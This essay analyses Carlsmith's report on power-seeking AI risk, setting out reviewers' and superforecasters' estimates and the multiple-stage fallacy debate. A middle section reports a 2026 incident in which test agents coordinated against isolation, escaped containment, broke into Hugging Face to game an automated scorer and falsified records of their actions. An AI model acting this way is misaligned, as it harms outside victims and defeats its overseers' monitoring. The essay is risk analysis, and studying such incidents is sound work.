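Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he accepted the 65% for premise 4 but lowered the 40% for premise 5 to 20%. He thinks correction will be much easier than Carlsmith supposes, because a misaligned system would emerge among many other capable actors that could keep it in check.

Aschenbrenner sees human society as a collection of "depraved agents" that restrain one another by competing. He describes China as a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. His other example is Amazon, which is very powerful and has aims that differ from society's, but which society more or less directs towards useful ends. He expects similar mechanisms to work on AI unless one system suddenly becomes far more capable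 than everything around it.

He also expects other AI systems to help. Specialised programs could defend computer networks, and an American military system could fight a Chinese one. Because computing hardware is physical, a navy could intercept shipments and missiles could destroy data centres. A frightening failure might lead to a moratorium, during which researchers could use safer systems to work on alignment. He thinks people are usually too cautious about new technology. As an example, he notes that no country ran human challenge trials for Covid vaccines in 2020, though a country that did so might have had a vaccine six months or more earlier and gained a huge competitive advantage.

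Carlsmith replied in the document that powerful systems could hold one another in check without leaving people any power. He imagines several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None can defeat the others, but people can no longer compete with any of them.

Aschenbrenner is right only if humans remain competitive, and Carlsmith sees two ways they might. They might build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would be excellent but may be too difficult. Or they might rely on other advantages, such as simpler AI tools, control of hardware, existing armies and useful work from systems they cannot fully trust. Carlsmith regards this second approach as a temporary fix, if it works at all, because the most advanced systems keep improving. He suspects this is the main source of the disagreement.

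The other AI systems may be misaligned too. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different systems would all fail in a correlated way. Carlsmith replies that if nobody has worked out how to build aligned APS systems, everyone who builds APS systems will build misaligned ones, which is an obvious source of correlation. The systems' failures could be correlated without the systems conspiring or even cooperating. Getting one system to fight another as intended would require enough control over its incentives that the problem is close to the original alignment problem. An owner who wanted it to win would also be tempted to give it more autonomy and resources.

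Carlsmith is also doubtful about the moratorium. A system would have to frighten people enough to halt a profitable industry worldwide, yet be too weak to succeed, and he thinks few systems would fall in that range. He does not assume that people would reverse every seizure of power short of a takeover. A system that had escaped onto the internet and was quietly making money might become one more problem the world lived with.

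The order of the premises favours Carlsmith, because premise 5 assumes that aligned systems are much harder to build and that existing checks have already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. China and Amazon are examples from a world in which neither is true. But "much harder" does not mean impossible, and some of the defenders Aschenbrenner names, such as navies and specialised security programs, do not depend on aligned APS systems. Carlsmith also expects complicated bargaining between people and moderately powerful misaligned systems, which he finds somewhat reassuring. Part of the gap between 20% and 40% may come from different definitions, since Aschenbrenner counted mostly disempowerment that would be catastrophic.

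### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2020, Garfinkel said there were no examples yet of the warnings he expected. By 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had recorded 44 such examples, in which large AI companies' agents went against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

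The July attack on Hugging Face was especially serious. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that it did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

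The agents had a narrow objective, and access to other people's computers was useful for it, as instrumental convergence predicts. Nothing in this suggests that they valued power for its own sake. Carlsmith had listed breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access and manipulating reward channels among the behaviours that should make people "sit up straight".

OpenAI's response was slow. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

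| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and blocks the routes the agents had used |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
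| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its own agents with the attack, and it begins containment |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down all known work with this family of models, then stops training the main one |
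| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

The early July repairs are a small example of how a developer can recognise a problem without solving it. OpenAI blocked particular routes, and agents found another within days. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. The leaders of incident response did not at first grasp that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

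It is also unclear how much of the attack anyone stopped. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended then. OpenAI's containment did interrupt later activity inside its own network, but even there OpenAI took six more days to find the last version of a model that it had built and stored itself.

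Some of the evidence supports Aschenbrenner. Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it about them, so another organisation's defences worked without the developer's help. OpenAI also reports that the automated review it uses for its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more, when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These are OpenAI's own measurements, made after the event.

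The agents' cooperation fits less well with Aschenbrenner's view that it would be particularly hard for many AI systems to deceive people together, because any of them might defect. In July more than 50 agents joined the message board within hours, and some gathered information for the group at a higher risk of failing their own tasks. But they came from one developer, were taking the same kind of test and had the same goal, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether rival militaries' systems would cooperate.

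Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a much darker conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents worked hard to find ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Cotra argues that they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators, as future groups of agents may do. This is very close to Carlsmith's worry that warnings may stop appearing, and it suggests that visible misbehaviour and the ability to conceal it may arrive at almost the same time.

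Her estimate that the incident "feels like" more than half the way from earlier cheating to a full AI takeover deserves less weight, since nobody has a way to measure that distance. She presents it as a personal view. The joint investigation was narrower and did not examine OpenAI's planned repairs. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of them, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

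### Pauses, restarts and an accord

OpenAI halted development of its models in July and again in September. The second halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer, according to Condon (2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

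The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger for the pause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, repaired the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, but no route they could trivially exploit while hiding from the company's monitors.

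This response was much more decisive than the one in June, when staff let a suspicious test continue. People also got useful defensive work from systems they do not fully trust, which Carlsmith had called at best a temporary fix. But outsiders could not confirm that the repairs worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

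Better containment also doesn't change the agents' objectives. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the July attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The company plans to work on alignment as well as containment, monitoring and incident response. An 11-day pause is long enough to patch software, but probably not to solve a problem that Carlsmith thought might remain unsolved for decades.

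Governments also responded, mostly without compelling companies to act. On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have internal teams check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make an independent board committee responsible for enforcing repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, that President Trump called it "morally binding", and that it does not appear to cover the wider industry.

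The same law firm describes an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, which could compel executives to testify. Trump also set up a federal task force on 4 October, which is due to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He had agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

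By December the accord had some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" for their board committees to meet by then. These are signs of a corrective feedback loop, since an incident in July led to new controls within months. The hard test will be whether a company complies when an auditor tells it to stop something profitable.

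### From small failures to large ones

People detected the July attack, stopped the models involved, warned others and tightened their controls, all before anything close to a trillion dollars of damage had occurred. This is only weak evidence for optimism about correction, because people would probably have corrected a failure of this size in almost any world. The more informative evidence supports pessimism, since OpenAI had nearly two months of warning, repaired the wrong thing and learned of its own agents' part in the attack only after the victim had announced it.

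Suppose that somebody begins with Carlsmith's 40%. In a world able to correct very large failures, people might correct a small one 99% of the time. In a world unable to correct large ones, they might still correct a small one 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing one small success would lower the 40% to:

(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.99) ≈ 39%

Ten successes would lower it to about 31% if each were independent evidence. But incidents involving the same few companies and similar models are far from independent, and the count omits failures that nobody noticed.

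I chose the 99% and 95% for illustration, but there are good reasons to think the two should be close. In July OpenAI owned most of the computers involved and could lock away the models. It lost the use of a research prototype that no customer relied on. People who depended on misaligned systems for medicine, defence and much of their income would lose far more by switching them off, and might not control the machines on which they ran.

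A long record of successful correction would still be reassuring, but mainly because it would make premise 4 less likely. Carlsmith's 35% probability that premise 4 is false already includes the hope that people will respond well to warning shots, and premise 5 assumes that this hope has failed. Someone impressed by the responses of 2026 should therefore lower the 65% for premise 4 more than the 40% for premise 5. They might even have reason to raise the 40%, because misaligned systems that could do a trillion dollars of damage to a world that was good at correcting them would probably be unusually hard to stop.

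## Who gave which numbers

More than thirty other people have responded to Carlsmith's report with their own probabilities for its human premises. Their estimates for premise 5 range from roughly zero to 95%.

Twelve of the people who gave estimates were individual reviewers of Carlsmith's report, "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?" Open Philanthropy had asked for their reviews, and Carlsmith published them, mostly with his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters, AI safety researchers and a software engineer, but they don't represent any wider population. Most gave a probability for every premise and a separate one for the whole argument. An economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

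The other 21 were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment for their work. In September 2022 they each filled in almost the same survey as the reviewers, working alone. Ten were labeled "AI expert" and eleven "non-expert". Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. The group's final figures are the medians of everyone's latest answers after a last round of updates in May 2023.

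In the table below, "both" is the product of premises 4 and 5. The last column is each person's own estimate for the whole argument, which does not always equal the product of their six answers.

| Forecaster | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Both | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
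| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Nate Soares | 95% | 95% | 90% | over 77% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
| Superforecasters (median, May 2023) | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

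### Where the disagreement lies

The ten named reviewers differ more on premise 5 than on premise 4. Their answers range from 30% to 95% for premise 4 and from 0.5% to 95% for premise 5. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that disempowerment would be permanent, accounts for much of the difference between the two ranges. Without him, the highest answer to premise 5 is still almost five times the lowest, compared with a little over twice for premise 4.

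The superforecasters disagreed about both premises when they worked alone. One gave premise 4 a probability of 0.001% and another gave it 100%. Their answers to premise 5 ran from about zero to 70%. The AI experts among them were more optimistic about premise 4, with a median of 13.5% compared with 40% for the non-experts, though both groups were small. By May 2023 the overall median had fallen from 30% to 25% on premise 4 and from 13.5% to 5% on premise 5. New people had joined by then, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from forecasters changing their minds.

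The named reviewers and the superforecasters also differ more on correction than on deployment. The reviewers' median is about three times the superforecasters' final figure for premise 4 (deployment) and about eleven times for premise 5 (correction).

Although their total was low, the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to all three early premises: 80% that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 90% that there will be strong incentives to build them, and 58% that aligned ones will be much harder to build. They gave only 40% to premise 6, compared with his 95%, which roughly cancels out the difference on the first three. Nearly all of the gap between his total and the product of their medians therefore comes from the human premises, where his figures multiply to 26% and theirs to about 1%.

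Carlsmith said that reading the forecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He suspects that forecasters often have the same considerations in mind but weigh them differently, and that good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighing, which is also harder to argue about. He was unsure how far to defer to them on long-term questions, where their record is less proven, but he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He would have become more worried if their numbers had been high, so to be consistent he had to become a little less worried when the numbers were low.

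The divide also appears in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. However, the institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the project does not show what a typical superforecaster thinks.

Some reviewers explained their answers to the human premises. Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected advanced AI by about 2030, thought the world could fail to get suitable warning shots in many ways, and doubted that it would respond adequately if it did get them. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought Carlsmith had focused too much on rational costs and benefits in his account of deployment and too little on people's biases. He also wanted a separate premise for warning shots. Levinstein, a philosopher, wanted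 more discussion of the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, and of the possibility that people would simply hand power over. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objected that asking how to avoid a catastrophe, instead of how to reach a safe state, biases estimates downwards.

A total can obscure the answers on individual premises. Wallace, another philosopher, gave a lower total than Carlsmith, but only because he put the chance of feasible APS systems by 2070 at 10%. He was one of the most pessimistic people in the group on the human premises. Changing his feasibility estimate to 100% and keeping his other answers raises his total from 2% to about 17%.

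Even the product of the two human premises' probabilities can be misleading. The anonymous software engineer gave only 10% to premise 4, out of optimism that warning shots and feedback loops would prevent very large failures, but gave 90% to premise 5. The product is 9%, not far from Aschenbrenner's 13%. But if misaligned systems did a trillion dollars of damage, Aschenbrenner should think that humanity would probably recover, while the engineer should think that it almost certainly would not.

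### Soares and the narrow band

Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It has three premises, again with a deadline of 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 85%.
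2. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy: 95%.
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 77%. The last premise combines premises 4, 5 and 6 of the longer argument, so Soares leaves only 5% for everything that might prevent a catastrophe once the first two premises are true. Most of his hope is that AI will arrive later than he expects.

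Soares sees little room for correction because he thinks that an AI system could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that nobody else could stop it. He believes that the main thing a system would need to gain this sort of power is high-quality thinking. In his example, a system designs microscopic machines that spread silently until they are in everyone's bloodstream, then kill everyone at once. The system would not need a factory or an army to begin with, because it could get money anonymously over the internet and hire people to do laboratory work without meeting them.

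He also thinks small improvements in the quality of thinking can produce sudden jumps in results. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Similarly, a system that gets 90% of the way to designing a working nanomachine does not get a machine with 90% of the effect.

If he is right, there is only a narrow range of ability in which a system could do a trillion dollars of damage but could not kill everyone, and AI development might pass through it in a weekend. Large warning shots that could make people act would therefore be rare, and the first really serious failure would usually kill everyone.

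Carlsmith was only partly persuaded. He argued that flying is sharply different from not flying, but that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and it took time to develop more useful ones that could cross the Atlantic. He thought nanotechnology that almost worked might also be useful in limited ways. He found the comparison between engineers and children more convincing, and accepted that a modestly larger model might think much better. He was also sympathetic to the narrow band idea, and said he had been considering changing his figure for premise 5 because humanity may so often lose everything in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage.

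Soares expects people to make poor use of any warning they get. He calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that it would not end gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He argues that this research has doubtful benefits and only a handful of academics defending it, while AI has enormous businesses behind it and visible economic benefits. He therefore expects restrictions on AI to be much harder to achieve. Carlsmith found this example "fairly compelling".

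Carlsmith thinks a bad enough incident would change people's behaviour. He imagines a rogue system that crashes the financial system and releases a biological weapon, killing 50 million people, before governments stop it by turning off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. He can readily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb one another's largest computing centres. Soares agreed that such an incident might be enough, but he doesn't expect one, because a system that could do so much damage could probably complete a takeover.

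Soares is equally pessimistic about deployment. He can imagine developers catching a system planning to kill everyone and retraining it until the plans no longer appear. A government might already have stolen a copy, and the developers might then release their own version because they think it is safer. In that world, a system would not have to look very good before someone used it. Carlsmith found the stolen copy easy to imagine, but thought developers would react much more strongly if they saw a literal plan for human extinction.

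The events of 2026 are some evidence against Soares's expectations about people. He had predicted that even a major warning would hardly slow research, but companies paused training after comparatively small incidents. Still, the pauses lasted days or weeks, and nobody came close to a ban. The incidents are weaker evidence about the narrow band. AI agents have visibly misbehaved while still far too weak to take over, but Soares never denied that small failures would come first. His claim concerns systems that can do a trillion dollars of damage, and no system has yet done that much.

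Combining Soares's estimates for the two premises about human conduct with Carlsmith's for the other four gives about 18%. That is more than three times Carlsmith's total, but much less than Soares's 77%. On a multiplicative scale, Soares's pessimism about human conduct therefore explains about half of their disagreement. The rest comes from his views about when AI will arrive and how hard it is to align.

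### A later estimate of being warned in time

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and gave his own estimate. It has the same form as Carlsmith's but starts from the ways humanity might be saved, and each probability assumes that the earlier ways have failed.

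| Way out | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% |
| More sophisticated methods align them | 70% |
| A near-miss warns people, who shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

For a catastrophe, all five must fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The 60% corresponds most closely to correction. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it very unlikely that AI will go from harmless to world-conquering with nothing in between. He expects a misaligned system to attempt a takeover and fail, reveal itself in a test that it mistakes for the real world, or kill a lot of people. He thinks people would then ban it, as some countries turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. Without this stage, his total estimate would be about 6.5%.

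Bentham's Bulldog has no separate stage for deployment. Once someone has built a misaligned superintelligence, his estimate depends only on whether people stop it and whether it is able to win. His figures imply a 32% chance that people fail to stop it and it is able to win, slightly higher than the 26% for Carlsmith's human premises. The conditions differ, since Carlsmith assumes that alignment is hard and Bentham's Bulldog assumes that it has failed. But the comparison suggests that the blogger's low total comes more from optimism about training and alignment research than from confidence that people can recover from a failure.

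Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied that 60% was wildly overconfident. He argued that an AI system would have to be strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch and stop. The system would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be only about one in three.

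Harms also disputed the comparison with nuclear power. Countries did not shut all their reactors after Chernobyl, and some are still building them. He thinks governments would be more likely to respond to something like an AI-designed biological weapon by closing civilian projects and spending heavily on military ones, in a race with other countries. When he asked what the smallest sufficient warning might be, Bentham's Bulldog said perhaps the first murder or long-running criminal enterprise by an AI system. It is hard to see why one murder would lead every major government to give up a technology it regarded as vital to national security.

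The objection about governments is stronger than the arithmetic behind it. The 80% figures are only illustrative, and the five conditions are not equally demanding. People who had already united against a dangerous system might be quite likely to defeat it, but a permanent worldwide ban might be much harder to achieve. Replacing 60% with one in three would raise the total only from 2.6% to about 4.4%. The two men disagree far more about whether training and alignment research will work.

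### How much precision the figures have

All these numbers are *credences*, or degrees of belief, and there are no past takeovers to base them on. Taking a median reduces the effect of unusual individual answers, but doesn't make up for the lack of data. Almost all of the answers to Carlsmith's survey predate the incidents and company decisions of 2026.

The same person can give quite different estimates of what should be the same probability. After using the three-premise version, Soares quickly filled in all six premises and gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He thought his real estimate was above even 77%, partly because a catastrophe might happen in ways the premises do not cover. One superforecaster's answers multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to about 44%, compared with his stated overall estimate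 of 65%.

The wording of the questions also makes some answers hard to interpret. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things, and Carlsmith averaged the two sets. Another gave an overall probability of "20% or around 0%". As a group, the superforecasters put the chance of APS systems by 2070 at 80%, but the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the same date at 40%. These answers are compatible because the terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

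Changing the question can also change how worried forecasters appear. The superforecasters gave 1% to Carlsmith's whole six-premise argument by 2070. They gave 6% to humanity going extinct or losing most of its potential by 2200 through losing control of AGI, assuming that AGI existed by 2070. Besides assuming AGI, the second question allows another 130 years and does not require a catastrophe to follow Carlsmith's six steps. Quoting either figure as "what superforecasters think about AI risk" would leave out most of the question they answered.

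Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% expresses his own uncertainty, and reasonable people can give estimates outside it, as half of the ten named reviewers did. His warning about precision applies even more to very small totals. Thorstad's total of 0.00002%, which looks much more exact than Carlsmith's 5%, depends on answers of 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment. Many people would find it hard to distinguish either answer from 1%, but using 1% for both would have made his total twenty times as high.

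## The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think estimates like Carlsmith's come out low because of their multi-stage form. Yudkowsky coined the term *multiple-stage fallacy* for the alleged error of listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and concluding that the outcome is unlikely. He objects that a determined person can make almost any claim look unlikely this way, including claims that turn out to be true.

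### Silver's six stages

*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets out the charge and its standard example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to survive, from the early free-for-all, through the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, to a possible convention fight, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, which rounds to Silver's 2%.

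By late March 2016 Trump had survived the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures implied 25%, from an even chance at each of the two remaining stages. Arbital allows that a low forecast may have been reasonable in August. The alleged mistake was giving Trump only an even chance at each remaining stage if he won the first four, since those wins would be evidence that he was a much stronger candidate than he had seemed.

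Correcting that mistake still leaves the forecast low. If the right probabilities were 50% for each of the first four stages and 75% for the last two together, Trump's chance in August 2015 was about 4.7%, more than twice Silver's 2%. And one surprising victory can't show that a method is biased, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

Arbital's explanation of the fallacy combines three problems. Forecasters do not revise their beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. They are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so every added stage lowers the final estimate. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome, as when Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight never happened. Carlsmith lists the same three worries about his own estimate. Insufficient updating depends on how the premises are connected, and overlooking other routes depends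 on whether every premise is necessary. Of the three, the reluctance to give high probabilities is the one that gets worse simply from adding premises.

### Why the number of stages matters

In principle, splitting a claim into stages does not change its estimated probability. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely could split it into two stages of 71% each, or six of 89% each, and multiply them to get 50% either way. But if 89% feels overconfident and the person writes 80% for each of the six stages instead, the estimate falls to 26%.

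| Probability given to every stage | 3 stages | 6 stages | 24 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.000006% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 29% |

To reach a total of 90% with 24 stages, a forecaster would have to give each stage about 99.6%, and few people would be comfortable doing that 24 times. According to Arbital, people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable to the fallacy. The markets' 75% for Trump winning the nomination implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Without a market to cite, both numbers might have sounded rash.

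The post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying conditional probabilities gives answers that are systematically too low, and uses AI takeover as its example. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

But a preference for middling numbers can also make a total too high. Someone who thinks a stage has a 1% chance may feel that 1% is overconfident and write 10% instead. This raises the product tenfold, which more than offsets writing 80% instead of 89% for several other stages. The preference lowers the total only if most of the stages should have high probabilities. Carlsmith and his critics disagree about whether his premises warrant high probabilities, so counting the premises can't settle the dispute.

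### Soares's criticism

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares worried that Carlsmith's estimate was "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy". He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* stages, their answers will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64 (about 1.6%) for Carlsmith's six premises and 1 in 8 (12.5%) for the three in his report's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%.

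The coincidence is weak evidence because people might reach many estimates between 1.6% and 12.5% for good reasons. Carlsmith also did not put every premise near 50%. His answers range from 40% to 95%, and six equal answers would each have to be about 61% to give his total.

Soares has a better argument about which outcome is made to depend on a conjunction of premises. Carlsmith's appendix includes "positive" versions of the case, whose premises describe how humanity might avoid catastrophe. Any one of these premises is enough for survival, so a person who gives each of the six a 50% probability ends up with a 63 in 64 chance of surviving. Soares was unimpressed that a 5% risk of catastrophe became a 95% chance of avoiding it, because the positive versions make the same argument with the premises negated.

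Soares offered a different positive argument, in which survival requires several things to go right. Humanity would need at least 20 years to prepare, alignment would have to be fairly easy, and researchers would have to take alignment seriously and be competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

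A person who always answers 50% would get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises and an 87.5% chance from Soares's three conditions for survival. Giving a moderate probability at each step therefore doesn't ensure a moderate overall estimate.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but did not accept that the two arguments were equally good. He doubted that humanity needs all three conditions. For instance, a research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem, and people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. The 22.5% leaves out all the worlds in which humanity survives without meeting all three conditions.

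He also thinks that some arguments really are conjunctive. The chance that somebody will win the lottery and then get hit by lightning on New Year's Day while a shark is eating them is tiny, and a forecaster should break it into parts. Forecasters need to divide an argument where it naturally divides. If Trump's chances depended mostly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a good forecaster would make that a premise and estimate it directly.

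Carlsmith considered three premises close to the minimum for AI risk: advanced AI arrives by 2070, alignment is a real and difficult problem, and people fail to deal with it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons, and he rejected the idea that he had lengthened the argument to lower his estimate. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive but still thought Carlsmith's numbers were much too low, partly because Carlsmith had treated survival as having many independent routes.

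### Would a pessimist write 65% and 40%?

The charge matters most for the human premises if Carlsmith thought human failure almost certain but could not bring himself to say so. He might then have believed about 95% for each of premises 4 and 5, but written 65% and 40% because they looked more respectable. The probabilities he believed would multiply to about 90%, whereas the ones he wrote multiply to 26%.

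Reluctance to sound certain probably doesn't explain the 40%. It might turn 95% into 85%, or perhaps 80%, but 40% means that the outcome is more likely not to happen. Carlsmith was also willing to give 95% to premise 6. Others who thought human failure nearly certain were willing to say so. Soares gave 95% to both human premises, and Kokotajlo gave them 90% and 95%.

Carlsmith's exchange with Soares suggests a simpler explanation. Carlsmith guessed that he was more optimistic than Soares about many separate things, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI will improve, how competent civilisation is and how well people can correct failures. He therefore put "significant credence on 'no'" for several premises to which Soares gave more than 90%, and the differences added up. Some of his doubt was about how people would respond. He cited the strong public reactions to the nuclear accidents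 at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and people's frequent suspicion of new and frightening technology. He noted that even a clumsy overreaction could help.

A milder version of the charge, that Carlsmith was a little too cautious on each premise, is more plausible. He might have written 65% where 75% was warranted and 40% where 50% was. Changing only those two figures raises his total from 5.1% to 7.4%. Nobody could detect an error of this size from the outside, and Carlsmith said his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

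Premise 4 also shows that the number of premises in an argument is partly arbitrary. Its single figure of 65% covers three conditions, from deployment to a trillion dollars of damage. A forecaster who estimated each condition separately and never went above 80% could give the three together at most 51%, but the same forecaster could still give the bundled premise 65%.

### The dispute over 80%

Critics often object to Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2. In one online exchange, a critic cited the 5% estimate as a case of the fallacy because it included only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". If the premise had been about that, 80% would have been strangely low and a good example of underconfidence about something obvious.

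Another participant pointed out that the premise concerns strong incentives, which is a stricter condition than somebody trying, and APS systems, which are a much narrower class than agentic AI. The critic accepted the correction. The participant who made it would have given premise 2 about 90%, or perhaps 95% on further thought, because some other kind of system might turn out to be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. Carlsmith has a similar reason for doubt, that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead.

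A third participant could hardly imagine a definition of "strong incentives" that the world did not already meet. They offered to bet on it, proposing a threshold of $1 billion a year of spending on building APS systems. The reply was that the threshold should be much higher, and that incentives should be judged by how attractive APS systems are compared with the alternatives once people can build them. Part of the disagreement arose because Carlsmith didn't specify in his report how strong an incentive has to be.

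Even if the critics are entirely right about premise 2, the total changes little. Raising the premise to 95% gives a total of 6.1%, and raising it to 100% gives 6.4%. One overly cautious answer has little effect, so the charge holds only if several answers are too cautious. The person who corrected the misquotation still thought that Carlsmith's report committed the fallacy, but for a different reason, namely that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems.

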